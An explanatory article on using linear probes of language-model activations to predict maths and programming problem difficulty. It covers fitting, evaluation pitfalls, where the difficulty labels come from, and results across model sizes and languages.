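# Linear Probes of Problem Difficulty in Large Language Models

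## How does a linear probe read difficulty from a language model?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to find out what information a network contains. Since 2025 several groups have applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict how hard a maths or programming problem is. They run the language model on the problem, stop it before it starts writing its answer, and use the probe to convert its internal state into a difficulty score.

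Researchers are interested in these scores largely because other ways of measuring difficulty take more money or computation. People who build benchmarks, or who want to train a model on easy problems first, need to know which problems are hard. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that human annotation is expensive and prone to subjective bias. Having a model attempt each problem many times and counting its failures requires no annotators, but it takes a lot of computation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 answers per problem from its smaller models. At that rate, the 12,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset would require 625,000 written solutions per model. A probe needs only a single pass over the text of each new problem. It must first be trained on labels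 from people or models, but some studies have used only about 500 of them.

### From the text of a problem to a list of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer computes a new list for each token. This new list is the token's *activation* at that layer. It is a few thousand numbers long in most models that researchers have probed.

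Each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of computing a new one from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this running sum, called the *residual stream*. For each token, a layer takes the incoming activation, adds the output of its attention heads, then adds the output of its feed-forward block, and passes the total on. Because layers only add to the sum, information from an early layer can still be present many layers later.

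The feed-forward block transforms each token's activation separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a short list of numbers, called a query, for the current token. It also computes two more lists, a key and a value, for every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token's value receives. The head averages the values using these weights, applies another linear transformation, and adds the result to the current token's activation. Each layer has many heads working in parallel.

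In a model that writes from left to right, an attention head can use only the current token and the tokens before it, so the whole problem can influence the activation of the prompt's final token but not that of the problem's first word. The final token is especially convenient in chat models because their prompts follow a fixed format, the *chat template*, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The last few tokens are therefore the same for every problem, and any difference between two problems' activations there must have come through attention heads. The final token is also where the model predicts the first token of its answer, so a summary of the problem would be useful there, though it might not include difficulty.

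The text of a problem must already contain the information about its difficulty, but a linear probe tests whether the model has put that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain that a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer below it, but can change its form. To show why form matters, they compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump that contains more information than the photograph. A person in danger from the lion could process only the photograph in time to survive.

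### Fitting the probe

Researchers start with problems already labeled by difficulty. They wrap each problem in the chat template, run the model on it once, and store the activations at every layer for the last token or the last few tokens. The model's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the network at many points without changing it.

For one layer and one token position, the probe predicts a problem's difficulty as

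ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

over N training problems, where yᵢ is the label of problem i. The first term is the mean squared error, and Lee and colleagues minimise that alone. The second is a *ridge penalty*, the sum of the squared weights times a chosen number α, which makes large weights costly. Most of the other difficulty probes include it, for reasons that come up below.

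In a toy example with two numbers per activation, the probe has w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 5. A problem with activation (1, 2) gets the score 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 4.8, and a problem with activation (4, −1) gets 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 5 = 8.7. If their labels are 5 and 7, the squared errors are 0.04 and 2.89, so the second problem affects the fit much more.

Geometrically, the weights define one direction in the space of activations, the *difficulty direction*, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. In the toy model, the activations (6, 10) and (1, 2) are far apart but both score 4.8, because the step from one to the other is at right angles to w.

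Researchers don't know in advance which layer or position will work best, so they usually fit a separate probe for each combination and compare them. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems for this comparison. They try every layer, every token position in the closing part of the chat template, and eight values of α from 0.001 to 10,000. They then evaluate the best probe once on the test problems. Their probes have no constant b, but adding the same number to every score wouldn't change the order of the problems.

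Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) studied 60 models in an earlier paper, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, using five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems per dataset. They split the problems into five parts, fitted the probe on four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test set, then averaged the five results.

Some probes use a different design. When the labels are only "easy" and "hard", the same weighted sum can pass through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to give a probability that the problem is hard. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) does this, using a selected set of neurons as input instead of a full activation. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens at each layer and fits one ridge probe per layer on 497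 olympiad problems. It then averages the predictions of all the layers, which also removes the need to choose a best layer. Each problem's label is the logarithm of the number of tokens that one model wrote when attempting it.

### Scoring the probe

Difficulty scales are mostly arbitrary, so what users tend to want from a probe is the right order. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Take five problems, two of them from the toy example:

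| Problem | Label | Probe score | Rank by label | Rank by score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.9 | 1 | 2 | right |
| B | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 | right |
| C | 5 | 4.8 | 3 | 3 | wrong |
| D | 7 | 8.7 | 4 | 5 | wrong |
| E | 9 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 | right |

The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. With n problems and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other. The correlation depends only on order, so a probe that gave all five problems scores between 4.0 and 4.1 in the right order would reach 1 but still be useless to anyone who needed the actual ratings.

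For yes-or-no labels, such as whether a model fails a problem, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the model in the table fails C and D and solves the rest. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The probe scores the failure higher in five of them, all but C against E, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off between "hard" and "easy", so it suits cases where the cut-off is chosen later, for practical reasons.

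Either number needs a baseline, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned in training. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports that probes in language research also extract a significant amount of information from randomised models.

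### Too many weights, too many probes

Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers and the training set has 400 problems. The probe then has ten times as many weights as labels, so some choice of weights will generally reproduce every training label exactly, even if someone shuffles the labels at random. A perfect fit on the training problems is therefore not evidence that the activations encode difficulty, and Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements become meaningless in this situation. The ridge penalty helps by discouraging large weights, which are usually needed to match accidental quirks of individual problems but not to fit a pattern shared by many problems.

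The most important safeguard is to test the probe on problems that were not used to fit it. Belinkov describes a further check, John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *control task*, in which researchers fit the probe again on randomised labels and subtract that score from the real one. It suits properties of single words, because the same words appear in training and test data and a probe can memorise them. Whole maths problems recur less often, but an "unseen" problem may still be a training problem with a number changed. Ishraq and colleagues found that the 36 problems in one labelled set came from only 29 templates, and some of the problems differed only in a single constant. They therefore kept problems from the same template together when they computed their margins of error.

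Testing on fresh problems does not prevent bias if the researcher also uses those problems to choose the best probe. A model with 28 layers, five candidate positions and eight penalties yields 1,120 probes. If 100 of them had the same true Spearman correlation of 0.50, and each measured value had an independent random error of about 0.04, which is realistic for 400 problems, the best of the 100 would show a correlation of around 0.60. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller, but the chosen probe's score is always biased upward. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that when the selection criterion is noisy, choosing a model can overfit just as training one can. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that cross-validation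 does not fix this if the researcher chooses the probe outside it, because the repeated splits then never measure the effect of choosing.

Ishraq and colleagues give a clear example from a competition on predicting whether a model's correct answer stays correct when the problem is reworded. The organisers' baseline probe had a reported accuracy of 58.4%, but its fits averaged 0.501 across layers, which is chance level. When Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer within each training portion and scored it on data not used for the choice (nested selection), the figure was 0.552, so much of the probe's apparent skill had come from picking a layer that happened to score well.

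For probes of a model's own success, the separate test set of Lugoloobi and colleagues shows the size of the effect. They report validation and test AUROC for 19 model-dataset pairs. The test score is lower in 15 of them, and the median drop is 0.045. That is tolerable, but the worst drops are severe. Two of these involve GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. At medium effort on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the score fell from 0.921 to 0.629. At high effort on AIME, an American mathematics contest, it fell from 0.761 to 0.286, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chance explains part of the AIME drop, because the test set has only 30 problems and the model solves about 96% of AIME problems, which leaves one or two failures to rank. Chance is a poor explanation for the GSM8K drop, because that test set has 1,319 problems.

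Lugoloobi and Russell report the cross-validation score of each model's best layer and position, without checking that choice on a separate test set, so their figures are biased upwards. For the strongest correlations, near 0.9, the random error with 500 problems is only about 0.01, so the inflation is probably a few hundredths at most. Weaker correlations have more random error and are likely to be inflated more.

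### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe passes all these tests, difficulty is *decodable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation predicts it for new problems. This doesn't show that the model *uses* that information, meaning that its output would change if the information changed. The researchers fitted the probe after the model had finished its training, and nothing in the procedure ties the weights w to what later layers compute. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may respond to some other property that correlates with difficulty, or that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers.

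Experiments have found that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image for the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count in those tokens. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those tokens, but the same swap no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks language models' activations down into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

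To test for use, then, researchers have to intervene. One method, *amnesic probing*, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy model, deleting the probe's direction changes h = (4, −1) to roughly (0.67, 1.08). The probe score drops from 8.7 to 5, the constant b, which is the score every activation gets after the deletion. If the model's answers then get worse, the deleted information probably contributed to them, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If the answers don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

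Researchers can also shift an activation along the probe's direction and see how the model's output changes, which is called steering. Ishraq and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using a probe that predicted reasoning length well. They shifted the prompt's activations at layer 15 by two standard deviations, once towards "long" and once towards "short". The probe's readings at later layers moved as expected, but the shift had no measurable effect on reasoning length. If reasoning length had matched the change in those readings, it would have been about 30 to 45% longer after the "long" shift than after the "short" one. The measured difference was about 0.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 10% either way. The experiment tested only one layer, one size of shift and one model, and the probe's signal spreads over at least 20 directions, so a broader intervention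 might still have an effect.

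## What counts as difficulty, and who supplies the labels?

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels measure. Ishraq and colleagues fitted their probe to the length of one model's answers, so it predicts length. Most other studies call their labels "difficulty", but the word covers several quantities that can rank the same problems differently.

*Human difficulty* is based on how many people solved a problem or how hard human raters judged it to be. *LLM-rated difficulty* is a language model's rating of how hard a problem is, which the model can give without solving it. *Model difficulty* is how often one model fails a problem under stated sampling settings, and *pooled model difficulty* combines the results of many models.

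Suppose most students who tried a contest problem failed to solve it, and its solution is now widely available online. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, found 90% of the problems from two recent American contests in the public data they started from, so this is common. A model that saw the solution in training may get the problem right every time. The problem's model difficulty is then close to zero, although its human difficulty is still high. A second model, asked only to rate the problem, might call it hard because it looks like other hard contest problems.

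### Item response theory

The simplest measure of human difficulty is the share of people who fail a problem, but it is misleading when different people attempt different problems. If 40% of olympiad finalists fail one problem and 40% of ordinary pupils fail another, the finalists' problem is almost certainly harder. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating people's abilities and the problems' difficulties together.

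In its basic form, the chance that a solver with ability θ solves a problem with difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A student whose ability θ equals a problem's difficulty b has a 50% chance of solving it. A student with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a problem with b = 0 and a 27% chance on one with b = 2. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of who solved which problems. Adding the same number to every θ and every b doesn't change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually rescale the difficulties afterwards.

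On a multiple-choice test, even a student with no idea can be lucky. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of six datasets with difficulty scores, therefore add a guessing probability c for each problem:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

With five options and c = 0.2, the student's chance of answering the harder problem correctly rises from 27% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 42%. Other versions of IRT let problems differ in how sharply they separate strong solvers from weak ones, or account for even the best solvers sometimes failing. Ding and colleagues tried these versions, but the simpler ones worked best on their data.

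To see what IRT does with the finalists and the pupils, turn the basic formula round. If everyone in a group has ability θ and a share p of them solve a problem, its difficulty is

b = θ − ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.6 the logarithm is about 0.4. If the finalists have ability 2 and the pupils have ability 0, the two difficulties are 1.6 and −0.4. The gap between them comes entirely from the difference in ability, so the estimate is only as good as the evidence about how the groups compare. That evidence normally comes from people who attempted problems in both sets, or from problems that both groups attempted.

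IRT scores also depend on the population whose answers produced them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a different way of measuring AI ability, points out that IRT cannot predict results on a problem that was not part of the estimation. A new problem therefore has no IRT score until someone attempts it.

### Counting one model's correct answers

Model difficulty needs no assumptions about a population. Researchers sample K answers from the model and count how many are correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate the success rate as

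ŝ = (number of correct answers) / K

and model difficulty is then 1 − ŝ. For GPT-OSS-20B they used only K = 5, instead of the 50 they used for the smaller models, because its answers cost more to generate.

If the true success rate is s and the K answers are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(s(1 − s)/K). For a problem that the model solves half the time, that is 0.22 with five answers and 0.07 with fifty. For one it solves 95% of the time, it is about 0.10 and 0.03. When the estimate is exactly 0 or 1, using it in place of s gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be quite different. A problem with a true success rate of only 55% has about a 5% chance of producing five correct answers out of five. For fifty out of fifty to have the same probability, the true rate would have to be about 94%.

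Five answers per problem (K = 5) are too few to rank problems reliably. If a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 80% of the time, estimates from five answers put the two in the right order 64% of the time, tie them 21% of the time and reverse them 14% of the time. With K = 50, the order is right about 98% of the time.

This noise limits any probe's measured performance. Suppose a model's true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A probe that predicted each rate exactly would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.85 with labels based on five answers, compared with 0.98 for labels based on fifty. The limit is lower still if most problems have similar success rates, because noise then accounts for more of the variation in the labels. Part of any gap between probes for GPT-OSS-20B and probes for the smaller models could therefore come from the labels.

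Drawing more samples reduces the random error, but the label still depends on what counts as success. If a model solves a problem on 40% of single attempts, it solves it at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Lugoloobi and colleagues also fit probes to yes-or-no outcomes of this kind, including whether the most common of several answers is right. The label depends, too, on the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, because a correct answer that the program misreads counts as a failure.

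### Pooling the results of many models

The simplest pooled measure is the share of models that solve a problem. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, uses this as a baseline. For each task it computes

r = (models that solved the task) / (models with a recorded result)

and converts r to ln(r / (1 − r)), which stretches the ends of the scale. A task that 80% of models solve gets 1.4, and one that 98% solve gets 3.9. High values mean easy tasks, so the sign has to be reversed to get a difficulty.

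This measure has the same flaw as a raw solve rate for people. If only strong models have results for a task, the task will look easier than it is. IRT can correct for that, with models in place of students. Neither method can correct for a weakness that all the models share, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Adding more similar models makes the estimate more precise, but no better as a guide to what people find hard.

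### Contest results: the AMC and Codeforces labels

The strongest human labels in this research come from competitions. The AMC part of Easy2Hard-Bench contains 3,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the AIME, and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The first two publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, and Ding and colleagues calculated the same figure for the HMMT from its published scores. They then fitted IRT to these percentages and rescaled the resulting difficulties to a range of 0 to 1.

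Unlike individual records, percentages don't show whether the same student solved problems in two contests, so they can't be used to measure how much the contests' entrants differ in ability. Ding and colleagues assume that a given contest's entrants are equally able from year to year. To put different contests on one scale, they use ratings from the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a competition mathematics website, which rates contests from 1 to 10. Their difficulty labels therefore rely on students' results to compare problems within a contest, and partly on expert opinion to compare problems from different contests.

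The percentages also reflect exam conditions. A student who runs out of time before the last problem counts as not having solved it. Ding and colleagues removed the answer options from the AMC problems before giving them to language models, but the students could see the options. The guessing term accounts for lucky guesses, but not for students who tested each option or worked backwards from it. The label therefore measures the difficulty of a slightly easier task than the one in the prompt.

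Ding and colleagues rate the difficulty of 7,663 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, using Glicko-2, a system related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Glicko-2 treats each attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem. The problem's rating goes up when the contestant fails and down when the contestant succeeds. The expected result follows a curve like the one in IRT, but the system also lets a contestant's ability change over time and gives less weight to opponents with uncertain ratings. Because the ratings account for who attempted each problem, a low solve rate among experts makes a problem look harder than the same rate among beginners does.

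### Leaderboard results: the GSM8K labels

GSM8K has no comparable record of people's attempts, so Ding and colleagues fitted IRT to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with problem-by-problem records for thousands of models. The GSM8K labels are therefore pooled model difficulty, based on how models performed on the problems rather than how hard they rated them. Lugoloobi and Russell call the labels "LLM-derived", which is accurate but easy to confuse with "LLM-rated".

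Ding and colleagues surveyed 50 students to check that the scores also reflect what people find hard. Each student saw ten pairs of GSM8K problems and chose the problem in each pair that would be harder for an average high school graduate, without having to solve either. Five students judged each pair, and the majority choice matched the IRT order in 94% of pairs.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The survey included only pairs for which the models' average accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, and the comparison excluded pairs whose IRT scores were too close to separate. More importantly, Ding and colleagues searched the leaderboard for a subset of models whose ranking of the problems came as close as possible to the human judgements. This selection produced some of the agreement, so a pool chosen without looking at the survey would probably agree less.

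The labels are also imprecise. Ding and colleagues list a few example problems from each dataset, with the standard deviation of each difficulty estimate. The table compares an example from around the 30th percentile of difficulty with one from around the 70th. The last column gives the difference between their difficulty estimates divided by their combined uncertainty.

| Part of Easy2Hard-Bench | Easier example | Harder example | Gap ÷ uncertainty |
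|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.262 ± 0.073 | 0.587 ± 0.085 | 2.9 |
| Codeforces | 0.204 ± 0.025 | 0.435 ± 0.025 | 6.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.301 ± 0.157 | 0.584 ± 0.232 | 1.0 |

If the errors are roughly normal and independent, there is about a 16% chance that the labels put the two GSM8K problems in the wrong order, and about a 0.2% chance for the two AMC problems. Two problems per dataset are too few to establish the average error, and two other Codeforces examples have much wider margins, of 0.122. But the pattern fits Lugoloobi and Russell's suggestion that noise in model-derived labels may be one reason their probes do worse on GSM8K.

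### Ratings: MATH and Omni-MATH

MATH gives each of its competition problems a whole-number difficulty level from 1 to 5. These levels are human judgements rather than measured solve rates, and they have no margins of error. They are also coarse. In MATH500, a 500-problem subset, the levels contain 43, 90, 105, 128 and 134 problems, so about 22% of pairs of problems share a level, and the labels give a probe no order to predict for those pairs.

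Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,428 problems in *OMNI-MATH*, most of them from olympiads and other advanced contests, and labeled their difficulty in two ways. When the AoPS wiki listed a problem's competition, they used the wiki's rating. Otherwise, they asked GPT-4o to rate the problem in steps of 0.5, giving it the AoPS ratings with example problems, the new problem's solution and the name of its source. They describe the benchmark as having "rigorous human annotation", but the annotators checked the answers and did not rate difficulty.

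As evidence for the ratings, Gao and colleagues report that the order of the competitions by average difficulty closely matches their earlier grouping into tiers. This is weak evidence because they based the tiers partly on the same AoPS page, and GPT-4o could see which competition each problem came from. Better evidence is that most of the models they tested solved fewer problems as the ratings rose. This links the ratings to difficulty for models, but doesn't show how closely the ratings match human contestants' results.

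### DeepMath's labels come from GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues trained their probes on DeepMath-103K, a training set of about 103,000 maths problems. He and colleagues, who built the dataset, labelled difficulty using the method of Omni-MATH. They prompted GPT-4o with the AoPS guidelines, had it rate each problem six times, and averaged the ratings. They list possible bias from relying on LLM evaluations among the dataset's limitations. Lee and colleagues mistakenly describe the labels as "manual annotation" and the dataset as "human-annotated", and they present their probe as a test of whether a model's activations agree with human annotations.

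DeepMath's difficulty labels are therefore LLM ratings. If a probe predicts them well, then one language model's activations can be used to reproduce another's ratings. That is still informative, because GPT-4o's ratings may follow human difficulty fairly closely, but it is not direct evidence that probes can replace human labels. Lee and colleagues defend the labels by showing that several models solve fewer problems at higher levels. Good ratings from GPT-4o would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't establish that people supplied the labels. Their separate test on MATH500 avoids this problem because it uses MATH's own levels.

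Averaging six ratings reduces random variation. If single ratings of a problem have a standard deviation of 1 level, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Averaging doesn't remove errors that GPT-4o repeats every time, such as any tendency to overrate problems with heavy notation. The AoPS guidelines are meant for contest problems, but most of DeepMath comes from online maths discussions. The sample problem that He and colleagues print is a line integral from multivariable calculus, rated 8. Ding and colleagues quote an AoPS rating of 5.5 to 6 for the February round of the HMMT, which they place at olympiad level. Calculus exercises don't have an obvious place on a scale of contest problems, but 8 seems high for this one.

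He et al. kept only problems that GPT-4o rated at least 5 on average, which left 95,000. A cut-off like this lets in some problems that GPT-4o happened to overrate and removes others that it underrated, so labels just above 5 are likely to be too high on average.

He and colleagues then added 8,000 problems at levels 3 to 5 from a project called SimpleRL. These problems very probably come from MATH, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of roughly 8,000 MATH problems at the same levels. He and colleagues don't explain whether they kept the MATH levels or had GPT-4o rate the problems again.

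Lee and colleagues report results for DeepMath problems at levels 3.5 and 4.5. Problems below level 5 can only have come from the SimpleRL group, and MATH has no half levels, so someone must have changed at least some of the labels. Most likely GPT-4o rated these problems as well, but neither paper confirms it.

The answer matters because the two scales differ. Gao and colleagues rate MATH as a whole at about level 2 on their AoPS-based scale. If He and colleagues had copied the MATH levels unchanged, a level 5 problem from MATH would share a label with much harder problems from the main group. The 8,000 problems are less than 8% of the dataset, but they include every problem below level 5. Lee and colleagues compare level 9 problems with level 3 problems to look for attention heads that respond to difficulty, so all the easy problems in their comparison have labels of uncertain origin.

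| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AMC part of Easy2Hard-Bench | Students' solve rates, with AoPS ratings to align the contests | Human |
| Codeforces part | Contestants' submissions and ratings | Human |
| GSM8K part | Results of selected leaderboard models | Pooled model |
| MATH | Levels from 1 to 5 | Human |
| Omni-MATH | AoPS ratings where available, GPT-4o for the rest | Human and LLM-rated |
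| DeepMath-103K, main group | Average of six GPT-4o ratings | LLM-rated |
| DeepMath-103K, SimpleRL group | Uncertain, probably GPT-4o | Probably LLM-rated |

### Disagreement between raters

Human raters disagree too, but there are few figures on how often. The MATH levels and the AoPS contest ratings come with none. Ding and colleagues publish the individual votes for one example pair from each of the three datasets in their survey. All five students agreed on the GSM8K pair, but they split four to one on a pair of school science questions and on a pair of common-sense questions. Some participants also complained that the science and common-sense problems were hard to compare, and none reported this for GSM8K.

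A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. If each of five raters independently picks the harder problem 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so the final label looks fairly reliable.

Ding and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, asking it three times to score both problems in a pair from 1 to 10. For the common-sense example, it rated the second problem higher once and the first problem higher twice. Its average score was higher for the first problem, while four of the five students had chosen the second. Across the full science and common-sense datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's order matched the IRT order in only 62% and 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These were not maths problems, and the IRT scores came from other models, so the result is only weak evidence of how well GPT-4o rated DeepMath.

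Ding and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about GPT-4 Turbo as a substitute for human raters. In an appendix, they write that its rankings resemble their participants' rankings and that this supports using it to check more problems. In their list of limitations, they write that its rankings did not closely match the human ones and call it "not a very reliable proxy for human judgment".

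## How accurately do probes predict difficulty?

The AMC and Codeforces labels give the clearest test of a probe because they record how people did on the problems. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to both for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The best AMC probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the students' results. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The best Codeforces probe used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and reached 0.81.

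These correlations are easier to understand as the chance that a probe ranks two randomly chosen problems correctly by difficulty. If scores and labels are roughly normally distributed, that chance is about 85% for a correlation of 0.88 and 81% for 0.81, compared with 50% for guessing. Most mistakes will involve problems of similar difficulty.

The choice of model makes little difference on AMC, where the probes' correlations with difficulty range from 0.82 to 0.88 across all 56 models with a result. On Codeforces they range from 0.52 to 0.81, and a correlation of 0.52 corresponds to ordering only 68% of problem pairs correctly. Noisy labels probably don't explain the lower correlations on Codeforces, because its difficulty ratings seem more precise than AMC's.

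Much of the variation in probe scores on Codeforces comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. In nearly every pair of base and tuned models, the probe scores higher on the tuned one, by more than 0.08 on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.81. On AMC, the average difference is less than 0.01. It is unclear why tuning matters more on Codeforces. The probes read the closing tokens of the chat template, which is rare in base models' training data, but that should lower the AMC scores as well.

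Training a model specifically for programming doesn't reliably make its probes more accurate. On Codeforces, probes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct score 0.04 higher than probes of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7 billion parameters, but 0.06 lower at 32 billion.

### Larger models gain little

Lugoloobi and Russell describe the effect of size with a power law. If N is the number of parameters and ρ is the correlation of a model's best probe, they fit

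1 − ρ = C · N^−α

The left side is the gap between the probe and a perfect ranking. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope −α, so a larger α means the gap closes faster as models grow. The fitted α is 0.045 for AMC and 0.066 for Codeforces.

Both exponents are small. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the AMC gap by 70^−0.045, or about 0.83, which would raise a probe's correlation from 0.84 to about 0.87. The measured scores agree fairly well with this, averaging 0.837 for the 11 models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 0.874 for the seven with 70 to 72 billion. With the larger models, probes rank about two more pairs of problems correctly in every hundred. Halving the gap would take a model about five million times larger, if the formula held that far.

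Probes have more room to improve on Codeforces, where the average rises from 0.60 to 0.70 between the same two groups of models. At 0.60, a probe puts about 71% of problem pairs in the right order, and at 0.70, about 75%.

The fit for AMC has an R² of 0.40, which means that size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap. Lugoloobi and Russell call this a strong relationship, but it leaves more than half of the variation to other differences between models. Individual families don't follow the curve closely:

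| Instruction-tuned model | AMC | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.860 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.850 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.880 | 0.698 |

Most of the Llama models' improvement on AMC comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models' scores stay level up to 32 billion parameters and then rise by 0.03. Part of the gain may also come from selecting the best probe across layers. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so the larger model has five times as many layers where a probe could score well by chance.

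### More labels and newer models

Lugoloobi and Russell chose each model's best probe without a separate test set, so their figures needed checking. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked them in 2026 on the full set of about 4,000 AMC problems, holding some out for the final test. Their probes had correlations of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.87 for the 7B version, although a baseline that uses only word frequencies reached 0.72. For GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model from a different company, the correlation was 0.83 or 0.84, depending on the reasoning effort.

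The main result therefore holds under a stricter test. Probes on the two Qwen models scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher than in the 2025 study, where probes on versions of the same models scored 0.82 to 0.84 with only 400 training problems each. That increase is almost as large as the gain from using a model 70 times the size. The two studies used different test problems, so extra labels may not be the only reason for it, but someone with a fixed budget would probably do better to collect more labels than to run a much larger model.

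Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which can pick up non-linear patterns. It tied with the linear probe on one model and did worse in the other four comparisons. If the activations contain further information about human difficulty in non-linear form, a few thousand labels were not enough for the network to extract it.

Ishraq and colleagues trained probes on four newer models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the length of Qwen3.5-4B's answers. On problems left out of the fit, the four probes' predictions correlate with answer length at 0.77 to 0.79. Predictions from any two of the probes correlate at 0.93 or higher. Some agreement is inevitable because the probes learned from the same problems and labels, but it still suggests that these models differ little in what a probe can read from them.

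Neither newer study fitted a probe to a model larger than GPT-OSS-20B, so the figures for 70-billion-parameter models on human labels come only from the 2025 study.

### The same problems in 21 languages

A probe that relied on particular English words would fail on the same problem in Turkish or Thai. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues tested for this in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) by using GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages. They trained a separate probe for each language and layer on about 3,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The split was the same in every language, so no probe was trained on a translation of a test problem.

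The table gives the average correlation at the best layer, first when the training and test problems are in the same language and then when they are in different languages. The layer numbers are also averages.

| Model | Layers | Same language | Best layer | Different language | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.82 | 30.1 | 0.78 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.81 | 22.6 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
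| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.80 | 12.1 | 0.76 | 6.1 |
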